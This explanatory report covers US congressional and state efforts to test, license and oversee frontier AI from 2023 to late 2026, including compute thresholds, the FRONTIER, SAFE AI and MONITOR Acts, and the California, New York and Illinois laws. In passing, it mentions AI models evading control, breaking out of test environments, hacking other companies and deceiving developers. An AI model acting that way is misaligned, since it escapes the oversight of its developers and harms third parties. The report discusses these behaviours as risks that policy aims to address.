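# Proposals for Congress to Assess and Oversee Frontier AI in the United States

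## Frontier AI, federal agencies and how Congress can act

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Since 2023, members of the US Congress have proposed that the federal government test these models, supervise the companies that build them and, in some bills, stop dangerous models. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the subject. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills: a revised FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat; a draft SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and a Republican; and the MONITOR Act from Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. For now, federal agencies can test new models only with the developers' consent, and binding rules come from a few states. California and New York have enacted frontier AI laws, and Illinois legislators passed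 one that still awaited signature in June, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have told the White House they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### What counts as a frontier model

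A law on frontier models has to define them, and most of the bills do so with a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations (single additions or multiplications, for example) in training above which a model is covered. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text that Trahan wrote with Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. Foundation models learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The California, New York and Illinois measures use the same threshold.

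A developer can estimate where a model will fall before training it. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct that prediction. So the usual estimate is:

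operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters (the ones it uses on any given token) on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, the same model takes 9 × 10^25 and falls below it. However, the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) counts the original run plus any later substantial modification, and the bill names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Another 2 × 10^25 operations of such training would put the model trained on 15 trillion tokens over the threshold.

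Computing power is a practical measure because a company knows how much it will use before training starts, but can find out what a model can do only by testing it. The FRONTIER Act can therefore treat a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a qualifying run. Runs of this size are also very expensive, so the threshold excludes universities and most start-ups. To further protect smaller developers, the bill limits many of its duties to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

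Still, computation is a rough proxy for danger near the bill's threshold. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of skill, a developer could match the example model with 6 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations under the bill. The count also excludes the computation used to run a model after training. Letting a model reason for longer, or running many copies on one problem, can improve its results without adding to the training total.

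The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the threshold to account for efficiency gains. This addresses the problem of cheap hardware pushing harmless models above the threshold, but not that of dangerous models falling below it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act has no fixed number and would instead have the Secretary of Commerce set the thresholds by regulation, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The executive branch is trying to measure ability directly. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Measuring ability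 gets closer to what people worry about, but it works only once there is a model to test, and outsiders cannot check a classified result.

### The harms the bills address

Most of these bills address catastrophic risk, and each sets its own numerical thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. Three kinds of harm recur in the bills.

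One risk is help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act covers only assistance that is not publicly available, so repeating information from a textbook does not count.

Another worry is that a model could do the skilled work of a cyberattack itself. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says advanced models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and run complex operations with little human input.

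The remaining one is loss of control, which the bill describes as a model "evading control" of its developer or user. Sponsors now speak of it as something that has started to happen. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complains of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. A related concern is AI that builds better AI. Rep. Whitesides' office describes a bill that would have a federal testing office track how far systems can research and develop their own successors.

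Congress handles deepfakes, children's chatbots and layoffs mostly in separate bills. One of these, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, became law in May 2025 and makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent. It was the only statute on Steptoe's selective list in August 2026.

### How a proposal becomes binding

A bill is a proposed statute. Any member can introduce one, and it then receives a number and goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber, but it usually does nothing. A favorable committee vote does not guarantee a floor vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Both chambers must then pass identical text within the same two-year Congress, because unfinished bills expire when it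 ends. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the date on the release carried by Targeted News Service, so a member will have to reintroduce it unless it passes within a month.

Some sponsors first publish a discussion draft, which has no bill number and is not before a committee. Obernolte said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that he and Trahan were releasing their June draft to hear from stakeholders and experts before formally introducing a bill. Comments at this stage can matter. Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, opposed the June draft because it would have overridden too much state law. The sponsors narrowed that part over seven weeks, and the group endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. The SAFE AI Act is now a discussion draft.

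A bill is hardest to pass in the Senate, where a minority can keep debate open on most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to close it. Democrats used this rule on 30 September 2026 to block a Republican bill on voter ID and congressional stock trading, and Republicans won over no Democrats (News From The States, *US Senate Dems block bill curbing congressional stock trading*, 2026). Democrats take over Congress in January, and the same rule will work against them unless they hold 60 Senate seats.

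The president can also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A veto is a real possibility. In September Trump called alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A new majority can call hearings without him, but to make law it needs his signature or many Republican votes.

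### What a president can do alone

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds officials, but it can impose duties on a private company only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's order seizing the country's steel mills because no act of Congress had authorized it. Requiring companies to get a license before releasing a model, and fining those that release one without it, would take a new law, which only Congress can make. Congress would also have to fund the office that issues the licenses. The FRONTIER Act could set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which an executive order could not do.

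Trump's June order stays within these limits. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c) of the Federal Register text, nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Section 5 limits the whole order to existing law and available funds.

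An old statute can still give an executive order some force. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand reports from developers of the largest models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and a later president could revoke Trump's just as quickly. Informal pressure may also achieve a good deal. Hashim and colleagues say the licensing scheme in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which suggests that companies already treat a White House request as close to a requirement. Officially, though, the arrangement is self-regulation, and Duball describes the September accord between the White House and the companies that way in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

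### Rulemaking and preemption

Statutes rarely settle every detail, so Congress usually tells an agency to fill in the rest by rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers the important ones and issues a final rule, which companies can challenge in court. This takes time. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is progressing so quickly.

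A federal statute can also displace state law, which is called preemption. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a conflicting state rule gives way, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have imposed a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not on state laws about how people use them. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that this distinction would be hard to apply. A state chatbot law might require a company to change how it trains the underlying model, and a court would then have to decide whether the law regulates development or use. The July bill limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk matters the bill covers.

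Congress could instead set a federal floor, a national minimum that leaves states free to require more. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as such a floor, and none of the three bills now under consideration would preempt stronger state laws.

### The agencies

Three parts of the federal government appear in most of the proposals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models by agreement with their developers. The Department of Energy maintains the country's nuclear weapons and runs 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and long experience with classified work. The Department of Homeland Security contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks and helps power grid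 operators, hospitals and banks protect theirs.

### From disclosure to prohibition

The proposals differ most in how much control they would take from developers. The least restrictive step is disclosure, in which a developer publishes its safety framework (its written rules for finding and reducing catastrophic risk) and reports on each new model. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act both start with disclosure.

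Incident reporting requires the developer to tell the government when something goes wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters). The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, and New York allows 72 hours.

In a narrow audit, an outsider checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass easily. In a wider audit, the outsider judges whether the company's precautions are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require both from the biggest developers and would leave the wider judgment to government-licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations.

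If testing is mandatory, the evidence no longer depends on the company's cooperation. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Energy Department to run a testing program for advanced AI. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use. Testing before internal use matters because a developer can use a powerful model for its own research for months before selling it.

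Under the measures described so far, a company can still decide whether to release a model, however bad the results look. Requiring approval before release would give that decision to the government. The MONITOR Act would prohibit companies from releasing any advanced model without permission. The SAFE AI Act is a little less strict and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

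The most restrictive option is prohibition, which need not cover all AI. A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes a law that, among other things, requires the government to review AI products before release. The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI to limit how fast a company's models gain in capability and to require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

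Emergency orders, which let an official suspend a model when danger is imminent, are hard to place on a scale of oversight because a sponsor can attach them to an otherwise light bill. The FRONTIER Act, for example, does not require approval before release, but according to Steptoe's summary, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

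## 2023 and 2024: the first proposals for a federal licensing body

The best-known early call for licensing frontier AI came from OpenAI, which would itself have needed a license. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the company released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a US or global agency should license the most powerful systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. Several senators from both parties liked the idea. Over the next twenty months, members of Congress proposed various versions of it, but Congress passed none. The only federal reporting requirement for frontier developers in that period came from an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months.

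### The hearing of May 2023

Altman was most specific when Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licenses. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would then audit the results.

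Sen. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models such a law would cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide. He would have preferred a definition based on dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating what people believe, but thought that would be harder. He expected the compute threshold to move up or down as algorithms improved.

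Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the industry's methods, proposed a safety review before a company offers a model to about 100 million people. The developer would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harms, roughly as drug companies do, and outside scientists would check its evidence. An agency would monitor the model after release and could recall it. Because the review depends on how many people will use a model, a company could train a very capable one and use it internally without review, a gap that the SAFE AI Act is meant to close.

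The third witness, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, did not want a new agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and leave the technology alone. Existing regulators would enforce the rules. When Sen. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed her on licenses, she conceded that some tools might need one. Sen. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out a difficulty with IBM's approach, which is that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. A developer of a general-purpose model can't list its uses in advance, which is a good reason for a law on catastrophic risk to cover the model as well as what people do with it.

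The law firm Pillsbury named four senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing: Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker. Graham argued that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license, and that a company that could lose its license would have a strong incentive to behave. Welch said Congress could not keep up with the speed of technology and needed an agency that could.

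The subcommittee's two leaders were more doubtful. Hawley, the senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the companies they regulate. He suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, though he did not want to rule them out. Blumenthal, the chairman, said that an agency without money and scientific expertise would be no match for the companies, and that he could think of five failures in government regulation for every success.

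Another question was why a company would ask for a license. Marcus warned that burdensome rules could keep small competitors out while changing little at the big firms. Altman agreed that this was a danger and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. A compute threshold partly does this, but it helps a well-funded newcomer less, since the newcomer would face the full set of rules just as it became a serious competitor.

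### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In early September 2023, four months after expressing doubts about agencies, Hawley endorsed one when he and Blumenthal announced a plan for a licensing law. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), from Blumenthal's office, called the plan a legislative framework, meaning a set of principles for a later bill. The full text is only a few paragraphs long and appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

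An independent oversight body would register developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and developers of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would have to run programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers. The body's staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, to address the problem of regulatory capture that Hawley had raised in May.

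The framework has no compute threshold, but it gives GPT-4 as an example of a model it would cover. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, so a law based on that example would have covered smaller models than the bill does. The framework's conditions for a license all concern a developer's procedures, and it does not specify what test result should keep a model off the market. Anyone drafting the law would have had to decide on that result, which is probably the hardest part of a licensing law to write.

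The framework also includes Hawley's preferred remedy, which is to let people sue AI companies over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI. If the regulator missed a danger, injured people could still go to court. Other parts of the framework deal with watermarks on deepfakes, researchers' access to data, a public database of incidents, and limits on exports to China and Russia.

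At a hearing on 12 September, Blumenthal said he hoped for legislation by the end of the year, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). Inside Privacy (2023) reported a slightly more modest aim of a detailed proposal by then.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the plan at that hearing. He compared an AI license to a driver's license and called licensing indispensable for frontier models and the riskiest applications. He did not think one agency could handle everything, since the Food and Drug Administration, for example, would still have to approve drugs that involve AI. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer at the time, so the two companies' endorsements of licensing were not really independent.

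William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted licensing for some high-risk sectors but was unconvinced by the case for licensing frontier models. He called uncontrollable general AI science fiction. He argued that a model only turns inputs into outputs, so it can do no damage unless someone connects the output to something dangerous, and that in critical applications a person should stand between the two. This was a reasonable description of chatbots, but the argument is weaker now that developers sell agents designed to act without a person approving each step. Dally also said that no country controls a chokepoint in AI development, which would mean that a US license could not stop work abroad.

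Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, said audits, assessments and certifications are necessary but not enough, because companies tend to turn them into box-checking. He also wanted rules on how companies design AI systems, legal duties of loyalty and care toward the people affected, and bans on some uses, such as emotion recognition. His criticism applies to parts of the framework, because a developer could have every required program in place and still release a harmful model.

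Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced the whole framework as a bill in that Congress. They had already introduced one piece of it, a short bill on Section 230, in June 2023. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. In September 2025 the two senators introduced the bill for an Energy Department testing program, which Nextgov covered in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

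Communications Daily (2023) described licensing as gaining momentum that September and pointed to a separate bill from Graham and Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act would have created a commission to license the largest online platforms. The bill was mainly about platforms such as Facebook and Google, and it expired without a vote.

### The closed forums and the roadmap

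The day after Smith, Dally and Hartzog testified in public, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, opened a series of private meetings on the same subject, called the AI Insight Forums. He ran them with Sen. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Sens. Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The guests on the first day included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. Schumer said more than 60 senators came (The Washington Times, 2023).

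There were nine forums by 6 December. Their subjects ranged from jobs, elections and copyright to "doomsday scenarios" and national security (Fortune, 2023). Interest fell after the opening day. Participants told VentureBeat that about 20 senators came to at least part of the second forum, though the participants found the discussion encouraging.

Critics objected before the first forum started. In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, Warren said that tech billionaires who wanted to lobby for rules protecting their near-monopolies should do it in public. Hawley did not attend, and Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023) quoted the complaint that Schumer had invited the "biggest monopolists in the world" to advise Congress on how to help them make more money.

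The organizers had two main arguments for the closed format. According to VentureBeat, Schumer wanted leading figures to talk to one another and look for consensus while senators listened. Rounds made a more practical argument in NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, saying that without cameras there would be less grandstanding and senators would feel comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well. His argument has some force, since Kennedy had said in May, only half joking, that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might rush to regulate it anyway. Still, a private briefing for senators does not have to be the main venue for policy, and Schumer could have followed the forums with public hearings on a draft bill.

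The forums' goals were also modest. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer told the fifth forum that its goal was to understand the issues better, not to find a single solution. After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for the government to work up to at least $32 billion a year in non-defense spending on AI research and development. On frontier models, it only encouraged committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. It did not propose an answer, a licensing body or any penalties. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* noted that the group had left most of the drafting to the committees.

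In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that the secrecy did lasting harm. They lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings. They write that the Senate never released a full record of the forums and that the resulting report emphasized funding and had little on guardrails. They think the lack of public hearings contributed to the failure of later bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well. Their complaint about openness seems right, but their claim about the bills is harder to support, since Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings that had prominent witnesses and drew plenty of attention, and their framework still got no further.

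### President Biden's executive order

While the forums were under way, President Biden imposed a reporting duty that Congress had only discussed. His order of 30 October 2023 had the Commerce Department collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

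No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, so the order was written for the next generation of models. It did not let officials refuse or delay a release, even if a company reported alarming test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order's threshold of 10^26 remained in use, even though it was meant to be a temporary number for the Commerce Department to update.

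### The narrower proposals of 2024

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent Schumer's group a plan that was much narrower than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. It dealt only with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for work in one of those fields.

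Under the plan, a developer would notify the government before training such a model and would secure it against theft. The developer would need a license before releasing the model, with terms based on risk, so the government could allow wide sharing of a safer model and restrict a more dangerous one. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would have to check their customers. The senators left open whether the regulator would be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new coordinating body or a new agency.

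By December they had chosen the Commerce Department. With Sen. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, they introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which kept the 10^26 threshold and would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the department. The office would have reviewed covered models before release to judge whether developers had taken sufficient precautions against misuse for weapons or cyberattacks. The bill came closer than any other in that Congress to the licensing of frontier models that Altman had described. The sponsors introduced it about two weeks before the Congress ended, and it expired without a hearing as Romney retired.

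Sen. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, took an approach closer to IBM's in their Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, introduced in November 2023. The bill had no compute threshold and covered systems according to their use. Companies using AI for important decisions about housing, jobs, credit or health care would have had to file transparency reports with the Commerce Department. For the most sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure and criminal justice, companies would have had to assess the risks and certify their own compliance with the department's standards, but they would not have needed government approval in advance. The bill would have imposed no requirements for a frontier model, however dangerous, that nobody used for a listed purpose.

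The Senate Commerce Committee approved this bill on 31 July 2024, but it never received a floor vote. Thune is now the majority leader, and he and Klobuchar took up the subject again in 2026. The committee also approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, from Sen. Maria Cantwell (D-WA) and Young, which would have established the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in law to develop voluntary standards and tests. That bill also expired without a floor vote.

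The Department of Energy AI Act, from Sen. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia independent, and Sen. Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, would have built up the government's ability to study frontier AI. The bill's definition of frontier AI includes any model with more than 1 trillion parameters. Parameter count is a simpler measure than training computation but less informative, because models of the same size can differ greatly in how much training they have had.

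The bill told the Energy Secretary to run a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, including the risk that systems could help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, deceive their operators, or act on their own against human intentions. At least eight research centers at the national laboratories would have worked on AI, and the department would have hired and trained at least 500 researchers. The bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. It applied mainly to the government, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). It did not require any company to hand over a model, so the program would have needed developers' cooperation to test the most advanced ones. AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

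### The House task force

The House of Representatives started later and was more cautious. In February 2024 its leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, with Obernolte as chair and Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. In December 2024 the task force published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, none of which was to create a licensing agency for frontier models. The task force preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors. It also recommended an incremental approach because it believed AI was changing too quickly for Congress to settle policy in one law.

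The report said Congress could preempt state law, but it described preemption as complicated and suggested studying the existing rules first. Obernolte's position on new federal duties has since changed considerably. Nineteen months after the report, he and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for audits and emergency orders.

### Why no comprehensive law passed

Hickok and Rotenberg report that Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations on bipartisan AI bills. Republican objections mattered. Cruz objected to the Section 230 bill, and Sen. Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, objected in July 2024 when Klobuchar asked for unanimous consent to pass two bills on AI in elections. Republicans also controlled the House. But Democrats had the Senate majority throughout, and Schumer had the most control over which bills reached the floor. He never scheduled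 a vote on the Thune–Klobuchar bill, although Thune was the second-ranking Senate Republican.

Other participants had expected trouble from the start. Durbin said at the May 2023 hearing that the Senate's purpose was to slow things down, and that it was not designed to deal with rapid technological change. Schumer told reporters after the first forum that he thought AI legislation was the hardest thing the Senate had ever undertaken. The sponsors also disagreed about what to regulate, so a senator could support regulating AI and still see little reason to vote for someone else's bill. Romney's group wanted to prevent mass-casualty weapons, Thune and Klobuchar were concerned with decisions about people's jobs and loans, and Blumenthal and Hawley tried to cover both, along with deepfakes and children's safety.

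Kennedy's forecast was the most accurate, though a little optimistic. In September 2023 he predicted that Congress would take baby steps on AI and not make a grand bargain, according to the Jim Hamilton Blog (2023). The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the election bills or giving the AI Safety Institute a basis in law.

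## 2025 and 2026: state AI laws and the attempts to override them

While Congress let its bills on frontier AI expire, three states passed their own laws: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Over the same period, Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill, a defense bill and an executive order. All three frontier laws have survived so far, although only California's is in force.

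### The three frontier laws

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which was stricter than SB 53 and would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. He then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate such models, and SB 53 follows their June 2025 report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", since it relies mainly on making companies disclose what they do. Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

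New York's legislators also started with a stronger bill. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that they passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The changes also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

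Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk reported. It adds an annual audit by an outside firm, a requirement that legislators had dropped from the New York bill.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table gives their main terms, taken from a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

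| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
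| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 2028 for framework and audit |

These laws rely mainly on a safety framework that the developer writes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company decides what the framework says about each subject, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules but not for having weak ones. The Illinois audit covers only whether the company has substantially complied with the law.

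The rules bar an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and bar the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see anything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

Incident reporting has a larger gap. Under the Illinois text, stolen weights or a loss of control count as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. So if a model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, the incident might go unreported, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft of the federal bill, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm. State officials will probably receive few reports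 under the present definition, and they will not hear about many of the near misses they could learn the most from.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit from the state may matter more.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. The leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, so the law's main effect on them was to make a voluntary promise enforceable.

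### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom has since moved toward the kind of law he vetoed. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a way to shut models down (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November.

Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies instead of letting each company choose its own. Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and would need outside verification that they could contain and shut down a model. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California's *Governor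 Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

None of this is binding yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The auditing nonprofit AVERI, one of the groups that welcomed the report, wanted Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

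California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), he also asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the state's approach or at least treat it as a minimum.

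### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt to override state laws came before any of the three had passed. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill. It would have barred states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to use.

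The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium, since members had to vote on the bill as a whole. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation. Reconciliation bills are not supposed to include provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Sen. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. A state that accepted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

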